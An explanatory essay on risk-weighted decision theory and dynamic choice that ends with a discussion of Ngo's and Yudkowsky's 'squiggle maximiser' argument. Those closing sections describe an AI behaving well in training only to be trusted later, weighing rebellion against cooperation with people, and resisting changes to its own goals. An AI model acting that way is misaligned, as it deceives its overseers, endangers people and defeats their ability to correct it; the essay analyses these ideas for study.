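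The rest of life matters even more when it contains many similar risks. Bob values a single coin flip for $100 at $25. If he considers 100 independent flips together, he values them at about $4,718, or $47 each, because the good and bad results mostly cancel out. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) argues that risk-weighted theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does, given common assumptions about framing and about choices made over time. Bob's goal would still not be a sum over worlds, but he would choose much like someone whose goal is. He could avoid this by considering each flip on its own, but then his caution would depend on how he happened to divide up his decisions. Thoma thinks this undermines the theory's claim to describe a steady attitude to risk.

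## A choice made in two steps, and what non-separable preferences cost

If an agent's goal is not a sum over worlds, learning that one of those worlds is not actual can reverse her preference between two plans, even if both plans have the same outcome in that world. Suppose again that an agent with r(p) = p² will draw a red, white or blue ball, each with probability 1/3. Her risky plan has utilities of 10, 0 and 10 on red, white and blue, and her safe plan has utilities of 3, 3 and 10. This time she doesn't have to choose until she learns whether the ball is blue. If it is, she gets 10 either way.

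| When she compares the plans | Risky | Safe | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 4/9 × 10 = 40/9 ≈ 4.44 | 3 + 1/9 × 7 = 34/9 ≈ 3.78 | Risky |
| After learning that the ball is not blue | 1/4 × 10 = 2.5 | 3 | Safe |

Before the draw, the risky plan gives her a 2/3 chance of 10. Once she has ruled out blue, the chance is 1/2. The chance has fallen by a quarter, but the weight she gives it has fallen by almost half, from 4/9 to 1/4. An expected-utility agent would prefer the risky plan both times.

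Suppose she can sign a contract before the draw that forces her to take the risky option. Losing the same amount of utility in every world lowers a plan's value by that amount, so she would give up as much as 6/9, or about 0.67, for the contract. If she gives up 0.6, she ends up with 9.4, −0.6 and 9.4. But she could have had 10, 0 and 10 without the contract by taking the risky option when the time came.

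### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether she signs depends on how she makes choices over time. Decision theorists distinguish three ways:

- A naive agent always takes the next step of whichever plan she now prefers, without asking whether she will carry out the rest.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what she will prefer later and treats those later choices as fixed. She starts from the last choice and works backwards, ruling out any plan she would abandon.
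- A resolute agent picks the best plan at the outset and sticks to it.

Suppose the contract costs 0.5.

| Agent | Signs? | Takes, if the ball is not blue | Utility on red, white and blue | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Safe | 3, 3, 10 | 3.78 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Risky, because she has to | 9.5, −0.5, 9.5 | 3.94 |
| Resolute | No | Risky | 10, 0, 10 | 4.44 |

The naive agent sees no need for a contract because she expects to take the risky option anyway, but then she changes her mind. A trader who knows no more than she does can exploit this. Suppose she starts with the safe plan and pays 0.4 to swap it for the risky one. If the ball is not blue, she pays another 0.4 to swap back, since that moves her from an option worth 2.1 to one worth 2.2. She finishes with 2.2 on red or white and 9.6 on blue, whereas she would have had 3 and 10 if she had refused to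 trade.

A sophisticated agent would refuse the first swap because she foresees the second. A resolute agent would make the first swap and refuse the second. All three ways of choosing lead an expected-utility agent to the same result, because ruling out a world never changes how she ranks what is left.

### Turning down free information

A sophisticated agent may also turn down free information. Suppose she can choose between the two plans now or first find out whether the ball is blue. If she chooses now, she takes the risky plan, worth 4.44. She knows that if she finds out first, she will take the safe option unless the ball is blue. That makes her prospects worth only 3.78, so she chooses now.

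Briggs (2014), in *Risk*, gives a version based on the Allais gambles in which the agent refuses information even when it comes with a reward. She chooses between L3 and L4, with the earlier utilities multiplied by 1,000, so L3 is worth 990.1 to her and L4 is a sure 1,000. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is among the first eleven, and to add 1 to every outcome if she accepts.

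1. If she accepts and her ticket is among the first eleven, she will choose L3, as in Ahmed's objection.
2. If it is any other ticket, both gambles pay the same.
3. So accepting means ending up with L3 plus 1, which is worth 991.1 to her now. Declining means getting 1,000.

She declines, even though accepting and then keeping the sure amount would have given her 1,001 whatever her ticket. She would accept only if the bonus were more than 9.9.

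An expected-utility agent never has this reason to stay ignorant. The value of her plan is the sum of what it contributes if the ball is blue and what it contributes if it isn't. If she learns which is true, she can pick the option that contributes more in that case, which is also what she would want her later self to pick before she learns it. Information can therefore only help, provided that getting it uses up nothing she values and knowing it isn't unpleasant in itself.

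A risk-weighted agent avoids information only if it would lead her to make a choice she now disfavours. The agent with the three balls, for example, would not avoid learning the exact colour. She would then take the risky option on red and the safe one on white, which would give her 10, 3 and 10. That is worth 6.11 to her in advance.

### An argument for the sure-thing principle

Examples like these are the basis of an argument that a rational agent's preferences must satisfy the sure-thing principle. The economist Peter Hammond gave a well-known version in 1988. It has three premises:

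- Follow-through: the agent later does what the plan she ranked highest at the start tells her to do.
- Bygones are bygones: her later choices depend only on what can still happen. She chooses as she would if the remaining options were the whole problem.
- Steps don't matter: she ranks plans by the outcome they give in each world, and not by how many steps it takes for her to learn the result.

Suppose that both plans have utility z on blue. The argument then runs as follows.

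1. If the ball is not blue, the agent must choose between 10 or 0 and a sure 3. If bygones are bygones, she makes the same choice whatever z is.
2. By follow-through, this is the choice that her favourite plan contained. So before the draw, she already ranked the plan of taking the risky option against the plan of taking the safe one in the same way for every z.
3. If steps don't matter, these plans are just the gambles (10, 0, z) and (3, 3, z), and she would rank them in the same way if she had to choose between them at once. So z never affects her choice.

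The same reasoning applies to any other pair of gambles that agree in some world. An agent whose preferences violate the sure-thing principle must therefore violate at least one premise.

The Epstein–Zin agent gives up the third, since she cares whether a coin toss happens today or next year. A risk-weighted agent could do something similar by first replacing the later gamble with the sure amount she values equally. If she will learn about blue first, she replaces the risky option with 2.5 and the safe one with 3, which makes the risky plan worth 3.33 and the safe plan worth 3.78. She now prefers the safe plan from the start and never has to change her mind. But the risky plan is worth 4.44 to her if she learns the colour all at once, so she would still pay up to 0.67 to avoid hearing about blue first.

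### Letting ruled-out worlds count

In 1989, Mark Machina defended alternatives to expected utility by arguing that outcomes that can no longer happen still matter to a choice. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) describes his procedure. When the agent reaches a choice, she treats each option as the whole gamble she would have faced at the start if she had planned to take it. With the three balls, she still compares 10, 0 and 10 with 3, 3 and 10 after learning that the ball is not blue. She still values these at 4.44 and 3.78, so she takes the risky option and has no reason to pay for a contract or avoid information.

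Machina's own example of the parent with one treat shows why this can be sensible. Suppose she has tossed the coin and Abigail has won. If only what can still happen matters, the parent faces her original choice again, between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin for it. She preferred to toss before, so she should toss again, and so on for ever. To stop, she has to take into account that Benjamin had a chance and lost. (One could also count that lost chance as part of the outcome.)

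The parent owed Benjamin a chance, and he has had it. It is harder to see what the agent with the three balls gets from the worlds she has ruled out. The 10 she might have received on blue did nothing for her, yet under Machina's procedure it determines what she does next. If blue would have brought nothing, she would take the safe option. Two people with the same beliefs, desires and attitude to risk, facing the same options, would then choose differently because of a prize that neither can get. They would also have to remember what might have happened in order to know what to do.

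The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) leads to the same behaviour. His agent commits herself to the best plan and carries it out, even where she would choose differently if she met the remaining options on their own. In this sense, she too lets possibilities that have been ruled out affect her choice. The usual objection is that she may have to act against her own preferences. Once blue is ruled out, for example, she has to accept an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 by her usual standards, when she could have 3.

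Thoma thinks resolute choice can still be instrumentally rational. On Buchak's theory, an agent's utilities for outcomes capture her goals, while her risk function describes how she pursues them, so she doesn't sacrifice any of her goals by sticking to her plan. This answers the charge that she defeats her own aims, but it doesn't explain why she should go by how she evaluated the options when she made the plan. If she had first come across the same options a minute later, with blue already ruled out, she would have taken the 3.

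### Buchak's reply to Briggs

Buchak had claimed that both resolute and sophisticated choice can make a risk-weighted agent's behaviour over time rational. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argued that sophisticated choice can't. The sophisticated agent ends up with a dominated plan, meaning that some available alternative is better in every world. In Briggs's ticket example, she gets 1,000 when she could have had 1,001.

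Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when an available plan dominates it, so she accepts that the naive agent is irrational. But she denies that the better plan is available to a sophisticated agent. When this agent decides whether to accept the information, she can't yet decide what she will do afterwards, and by the time she can, she has already made the first choice. So she can never choose the plan that yields 1,001.

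Briggs anticipated this answer. The agent can accept the information and then keep the sure amount. Because she can take each step, the plan is available to her, even if she can't choose all of it at once.

Buchak replies that the answer depends on what an agent is. On one view, a person is a series of selves. Each decides for itself and can influence later selves only in the ways it can influence other people, such as by offering rewards or removing options. This view makes sense of sophisticated choice, but it implies that an agent's options are only what she can do now. On the other view, the agent is the whole person over time, who can choose plans, so she should be resolute and will get the 1,001. Buchak sees no reason to combine sophisticated choice with the idea that whole plans are available.

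Buchak compares the sophisticated agent's result to a game between two people to show what is wrong with it. With the three balls, the first player decides before the draw whether to pay 0.5 for the contract. If she doesn't, the second player learns whether the ball is blue and then chooses. Both players would rather have the risky option chosen freely than forced by the contract. The first values these outcomes at 4.44 and 3.94, and the second, if the ball isn't blue, values them at 2.5 and 2. But the second player would then prefer the safe option to either, so the first player pays. Both end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. Most game theorists would say neither player is irrational, because each did her best given what the other would do. Buchak says the same is true of a person's successive selves if rationality concerns only what one does at a single time.

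The comparison also shows how serious this drawback of non-separable preferences is. In most games of this kind, the players do badly because they want different things. These two have the same utilities, risk function and initial probabilities, and differ only in that one has learned something. Two expected-utility agents who agreed this much would never need to restrain each other.

Of Hammond's premises, the sophisticated agent gives up follow-through but still lets bygones be bygones. Buchak accepts that anyone who thinks rational agents should be sophisticated and also avoid dominated plans over time must reject her theory. Her supporters can either adopt resolute choice or hold that following a dominated plan in this way is merely unfortunate. She thinks resolute choice may be best for those who believe that a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack. Resolute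 choice seems the better defence, since without it the agent predictably pays for something she could have for free.

### Do past risks affect what people choose?

Cubitt and colleagues tested whether a risk people have already survived affects their later choices. They offered participants in Nottingham a choice between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group faced this choice straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would end the task with nothing. A third had to pick six of the eight squares, one after another, when only one was a losing square. The second and third groups each had a 25% chance of reaching the choice.

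At the beginning, someone who plans to take the gamble has a 20% chance of £14, and someone who plans to take the sure amount has a 25% chance of £8. Many people prefer a sure £8 to an 80% chance of £14, but prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, violates expected utility theory. If these people chose as Machina suggests, they would gamble more often after surviving a risk than if they had faced none.

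There were also reasons to expect the opposite. Psychologists have found that people in a good mood tend to avoid serious risks, and someone who has just survived one risk may not want to take another. If so, people should gamble less after surviving, especially after six lucky picks.

| Before the choice | People who reached it | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 48 | 56.3% |
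| One risk | 50 | 48.0% |
| Six risks | 46 | 52.2% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they don't fit either prediction. The experiment began with 377 people, but only 144 reached the choice, so it could have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with past risks raising the share who gamble by up to about 11 percentage points.

But Machina's procedure predicts a much larger rise. In a questionnaire afterwards, 53% of participants preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, but 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. A second pair of questions gave almost the same result. If people had judged the main choice as part of the whole problem, the share who gambled after surviving a risk should have been closer to 88% than to the 50% that Cubitt and colleagues found. The questionnaire answers were hypothetical, but earlier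 studies had found that real prizes make little difference to the common ratio effect.

The opposing influences could also have cancelled out, with some people looking back as Machina suggests and others not wanting to push their luck. The participants' own explanations make this less likely. When the researchers asked the 144 people who had made the choice to explain it, only four mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

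Some evidence points the other way but is harder to interpret. Thierry Post and others reported in 2008 that contestants' willingness to take risks on the television show *Deal or No Deal?* varies with how lucky they have been. But lucky and unlucky contestants also have different prizes left and get different offers, so they face different decisions. Three earlier experiments on choices over time found more evidence against other principles, such as follow-through, than against letting bygones be bygones.

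Since most participants violated expected utility in the questionnaire, they presumably violate one of the other two premises. They may abandon their plans, or they may treat a risk resolved in two steps differently from the same risk resolved in one. Machina's procedure could still be how a rational person with such preferences should choose, but most people don't seem to follow it.

### A hundred small bets

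A resolute agent has to decide how long her plan should be, which matters a great deal if she will face many risks. In 1963 Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of losing money overall.

An expected-utility agent can't have both preferences if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Whatever he had won or lost on the first 99 bets, he would prefer to skip the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. For the same reason, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. A risk-weighted agent doesn't accept this case-by-case reasoning.

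Suppose the colleague's utility is linear in money and r(p) = p². How much he values a series of bets then depends on how many of them he judges together.

| Bets judged together | Value of the series | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $235.70 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 10,000 | $491,537 | $49.15 |

(Thoma gives a slightly lower figure for 100 bets, $4,004.56, but the difference doesn't affect her argument.) The bets don't influence one another, and winning one doesn't make the money from another less useful. Yet two bets together are worth −$12.50 to him, while their values taken separately add up to −$50. So his goal isn't a sum over bets either.

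As the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches the average payoff of $50. With r(p) = p², he values a series of bets at the average of the worse of two independent runs through it. This falls short of the series' average total payoff by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the number of bets, so the gap per bet shrinks towards zero. Buchak proved a general result of this kind for repeated gambles.

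People rarely face a hundred bets as a package, but they do face them one at a time. Suppose the colleague can take one bet a day for a hundred days and will hear the results at the end. If he is resolute, he accepts them all. If he is sophisticated, he knows that he will refuse on the last day, when only one bet is left. The day before, he is therefore also deciding about a single bet, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. So he refuses every bet, although at the outset he would have paid more than $4,000 to make himself accept them all. Thoma points out that this reasoning works only if he knows which day is the last. A sophisticated agent who always thinks that many more bets are likely to follow may accept.

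Her main argument concerns resolute agents. Decision theorists commonly hold that someone considering a small part of her situation should try to choose as she would if she considered all of it. For a resolute risk-weighted agent, the whole situation includes every risk she will take in her life.

Thoma applies this to a commuter. Cycling always takes her the same time, while the train may make her late or leave her time for a coffee. Suppose the utilities match those of Samuelson's bet. If she plans two days at a time, she cycles both days. If she plans three, she takes the train every day. If she plans two commutes and a choice between a reliable restaurant and an unpredictable one, she takes the train both days and goes to the unpredictable restaurant. None of these choices affects how the others turn out.

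Thoma concludes that a resolute risk-weighted agent should treat each small risk roughly as an expected-utility agent would, because a life contains very many of them. Refusing Samuelson's bet would then be a mistake by the agent's own standards, even though one attraction of risk-weighted theory was that it made sense of such refusals. She thinks any alternative to expected utility has the same problem if it tries to justify refusing one bet and accepting a hundred.

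A supporter of Buchak's theory could let agents choose how far ahead to plan, or drop the requirement to be resolute. The colleague could then reasonably refuse each bet, and he would avoid a sure loss as long as he didn't pay to bind himself. Thoma answers that the theory would then give very little guidance. A very cautious person who thought about her whole life might accept the bet, while a much bolder person who considered only that bet might refuse it.

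Briggs similarly objects that a risk-weighted agent can't assign a stable value to part of a gamble and so loses a useful way of simplifying decisions. Expected-utility agents partly share this problem, since someone with utility √x also has to know how rich she is before she can value a bet. But when the stakes are small compared with her wealth, she can usually ignore her other bets. A risk-weighted agent can't, because other small bets may lead her to accept a bet she would otherwise refuse.

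Thoma's conclusion depends on the risks being small and reasonably independent. If a single coin toss decided all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the series would be worth −$2,500 to his colleague, a hundred times as bad as one bet. Someone whose job, savings and house all depend on the same local factory faces a risk more like that single toss, and a resolute risk-weighted agent in that position could still be very cautious.

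## An AI that fills the universe with one small pattern

Ngo's list of additive goals comes from his 2024 argument about how a very intelligent AI might come to want something worthless. The example is older and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Yudkowsky says he meant an AI that develops its own goal of making tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips, though people often tell this as a story about a careless instruction. He now calls these molecules "squiggles".

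Ngo does not claim that his version of the argument is new, that he endorses it, or that Yudkowsky would. It has three steps:

1. Intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns and use them. Someone who recognises a cat in a picture can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. So as AIs become more intelligent, there is strong pressure on them to compress their representations.
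2. The simplest goals are additive and broad in scope. An additive goal needs no record of how its parts interact, and a broad one needs no complicated boundary. A goal of making squiggles "in this room" depends on what counts as a room, which is full of human conventions and borderline cases. Physics gives a much cleaner definition of our light cone, the region that light from here could ever reach.
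3. The goals of increasingly intelligent AIs therefore get simpler, until they amount to making as many squiggles as possible.

Training might not prevent the third step, even though developers reward an AI for doing what they want. Ngo argues that an AI with almost any far-reaching goal has a reason to behave well in training, since people will then trust it with more later. Rewards can't distinguish between goals that all lead to the same good behaviour, so a pressure towards simplicity could change the AI's goal without changing anything it does.

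Ngo compares this to what happens to some people who think hard about ethics. Utilitarians replace many separate values, such as honesty and kindness, with the single aim of maximising total welfare. Some keep a long list of things that make a life go well, some count only the satisfaction of preferences, and some count only pleasure, which is the simplest view and the furthest from ordinary values. The most extreme want to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Ngo claims that sympathy for the pleasure-only view is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he finds somewhat worrying. But he agrees that most people who hold the view are not fully committed to it, so the correlation is weak evidence that greater intelligence leads all the way to hedonium.

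### Why the pattern would be small

The second step relies on additivity in general. Additivity over space is the kind that leads to one small pattern, repeated everywhere:

1. Divide the universe into small cells, and suppose that the AI's goal is additive over them.
2. Suppose also that the AI scores every cell in the same way. Additivity doesn't require this, just as it didn't require the farmer to value water equally in drought and rain, but one scoring function is simpler than many.
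3. The best universe then has the same contents in every cell. If there isn't enough material to fill them all, the AI makes whichever pattern scores the most per unit of material.

These steps don't involve probability. They show that the size of the pattern depends on the size of the cells. If a goal is additive only over regions as large as a city, because the value of each street depends on the rest of the city, the same reasoning leads to a vast number of copies of the best city, which might be monotonous but could still have value.

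Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for expecting small squiggles. If each object scores one point, an AI gets the most points by making the objects as small as they can be and still count. But in comments on Ngo's post (also collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*), he said nothing important depends on the objects being small. They could be giant mechanical clocks, as long as they have no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective". When Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to mainly value tiny squiggles, Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question, suggested odds of 1 to 3, and added that this could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He also said it wouldn't shock him if such an AI's goals were far more complicated than human ones. So his warning doesn't depend on Ngo's claim that goals become simple.

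### Squiggles and risk

Suppose an AI's utility is √n, where n is the number of squiggles. If it has material for 100 squiggles and nothing is uncertain, it makes 100, because more squiggles always mean more utility. If it must choose between 30 squiggles for certain and an even chance of 100 or none, it takes the 30, since their utility is √30 ≈ 5.48 and the gamble's expected utility is 5. An AI with utility n would take the gamble, which yields 50 squiggles on average.

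The cautious AI's goal, like a goal of √(total copper), is additive over worlds but not, as written, over space. However, squaring √n gives n, which is additive over space and ranks outcomes in the same order when there is no uncertainty. The argument for a repeated pattern therefore requires only that the goal become additive over space after some rescaling.

Ngo's conclusion about what an AI would do with a universe under its control doesn't require additivity over worlds. If Bob, who weights a chance p by p², wanted squiggles, he would value the gamble at 25 squiggles, so he would also take the sure 30. With enough material for 100 squiggles, he too would make 100. Ngo's mistake about risk aversion therefore doesn't affect this conclusion.

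Risk aversion could affect whether the AI tries to get that control. Suppose it can make 30 squiggles by cooperating with people, or rebel, with an even chance of making 100 or none. The AI with utility √n cooperates. But like Samuelson's colleague, it would accept the gamble if it could make a hundred independent attempts and judged them together.

Uncertainty can also affect the design of the squiggles. If the smallest design has a 50% chance of falling apart, the cautious AI may prefer a larger, sturdier one, even if it can make only 30 squiggles instead of 100.

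Complements, by contrast, change what an AI builds even when it knows exactly what will work. Suppose a squiggle takes one unit of material and a clock takes four. The table compares four AIs whose utility depends on the numbers of squiggles (x) and clocks (y).

| Utility | Built from 100 units of material | Choice between a sure 30 units and an even chance of 100 or none |
|---|---|---|
| x + 3y | 100 squiggles | Gamble |
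| √(x + 3y) | 100 squiggles | Sure 30 |
| min(x, y) | 20 squiggles and 20 clocks | Gamble |
| √min(x, y) | 20 squiggles and 20 clocks | Sure 30 |

Taking the square root changes the choice in the last column but not what the AI builds. Replacing the sum with a minimum does the reverse.

The AIs that want matching pairs would still fill the universe with small objects, but of two kinds. A commenter recalled Yudkowsky making much the same point, saying that an AI that wants to tile the universe with sixteen things wipes out humanity just as surely as one that wants to tile it with one. Ngo replied that his argument works equally well for an AI with many goals, because he is trying to explain why any of them would take this form. A goal doesn't lead to endless repetition if its parts interact over large distances, as the parts of a just society do, or if a second copy of something adds nothing.

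### Goals without a limit

An earlier version of Ngo's argument used the goal of making as many squiggles as possible, with no boundary. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate rationality constraints. This is a problem with the sum over worlds.

Suppose an AI gets utility n from n squiggles and can play a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, the AI gets 2ᵏ squiggles. The chance of this is 1/2ᵏ, so each of the infinitely many values of k adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Whatever the AI wins, it would give up its winnings to play again, although it knows that the new game will also pay only a finite number. Utility √n has the same problem if the game pays 4ᵏ squiggles, so the utility function needs a ceiling to avoid it.

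Ngo concluded that unbounded goals probably contain hidden complexity, and he changed the argument to use broad goals with a definite scope. A light cone with a finite amount of usable matter can hold only a finite number of squiggles. Another reader, Alex Zhu, noted that even "in our light cone" becomes complicated if there are many universes. Ngo set that problem aside.

Putting an upper bound on utility removes the paradox, but the AI is still dangerous. If its utility from n squiggles is n/(n + 1), that utility never reaches 1, but the AI always prefers one more squiggle.

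### Does a shorter description make a simpler goal?

Several readers objected that an AI can compress the description of its goal without changing the goal. One imagined an AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. When it learns the concept of an even number, it can store its goal in fewer bits, but the same five numbers still satisfy it. A smarter AI with a human-like goal might likewise find a shorter description of that goal and keep pursuing it.

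Ngo answered that some goals do not survive a change of concepts. Suppose someone wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round. To keep the same goal, he would have to maintain a second picture of the world with different laws of physics, in which every photograph from space is fake. It is simpler to adapt the goal, perhaps to going into space or reaching the poles. Less confused goals can become untidy too. Someone who cares about "air" and then discovers that it is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen has to decide how to treat slightly different mixtures. He could keep adding rules for them, or start caring about gases in general.

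This is a good reply to the claim that learning never changes a goal, but it doesn't show that goals change toward squiggles. A goal can fit neatly into a new set of concepts and still depend on the arrangement of many things. For example, another of Ngo's suggestions for the man who wanted to reach the edge of the earth is "pushing the frontiers of human exploration", which is no more additive over space than freedom or justice.

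A second objection is that smarter creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more things than a paramecium does, and a person wants more than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A more intelligent mind may describe any one thing more briefly, but it can also represent many things that a simpler mind can't. One commenter considered the reply that new concepts also allow new, very simple goals. But they allow new complicated goals too, so this is no reason to expect simple ones.

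How simple a goal is also depends on what the AI's concepts describe. Another reader thought of an AI as a function from digital inputs to digital outputs. For such a system, a goal about how matter is arranged throughout the universe may not be simple.

### From simple to systematic

In a follow-up, Ngo conceded part of the case against his first step, which is that compressed knowledge can be slow to use. One can in principle derive all of chemistry from the basic laws of particle physics, but nobody would want to do so every time they needed a chemical fact. He therefore replaced compression with what he calls systematicity, the extent to which an agent could derive its detailed representations from a few simple ones at the top. For example, a park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers what she knew about the animals in her park. She has more to remember, but her knowledge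 is better organised, and she can predict more about a species that has just moved in.

This gives Ngo an answer to the point about Tao, since someone can have thousands of complicated aims that all derive from a simple one. It also makes the argument less direct. Having many detailed goals is no longer evidence against it, but the argument now depends entirely on the claim that the top of the hierarchy becomes simple. Ngo says he can't rigorously justify the pressure towards systematicity.

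He gave two reasons why the pressure should affect goals as well as beliefs. First, the two are hard to separate, since wanting something is much like having a deep belief that it would be good. Second, an agent with many conflicting goals and no procedure for settling conflicts will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also keep finding cases that its old categories don't cover, and will need a principle for handling them. These are reasons for an agent to organise its goals, but goals can be organised around a clear principle without being additive, as with the parent who would rather toss a coin for a treat.

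### Goals that resist simplification

Ngo found a different objection more compelling. An AI that cares about its present goals has a reason to stop them from changing, even if keeping them makes it somewhat less capable. In *Coalitional agency*, the third post in the series, he therefore imagines an AI as a coalition of goals that bargain with one another. One of these goals is to make the whole system simpler. In this model, that goal prevails over the others only if it has overwhelming bargaining power, so an AI that maximises squiggles is a special case where the bargaining has broken down.

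He cites Garrabrant's argument that the result of bargaining need not satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose one part of an AI wants squiggles and another wants clocks, and the AI maximises the product of their expected shares of material, a simple form of John Nash's bargaining rule. Giving everything to either part scores 1 × 0 = 0. Tossing a coin to decide which part gets everything scores ½ × ½ = ¼. The AI prefers the toss to either of its results, as the parent did, so its goal is not a sum over worlds.

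Dividing the material equally also scores ¼. If both parts have goals that are additive over space, the AI will fill half the universe with squiggles and half with clocks. Giving up independence doesn't prevent this. People would be better off only if some part of the coalition cared about them and kept its share. Ngo hopes this would happen, because a much more capable AI could satisfy its older goals with few resources, but he calls these ideas speculative and warns against wishful thinking.

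His *distributed vs centralized agents* (2026) treats expected utility maximisation as a theory of centralised agents. Distributed agents, whose parts have more autonomy, are less efficient but cope better with situations nobody predicted. He has not yet found a formal definition of distributed agents, and he notes that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression. In the discussion that follows, he argues that even two agents with the same utility function may fail to cooperate if neither is sure the other shares it. Two AIs that wanted only squiggles might then compete for material that both would use in the same way.
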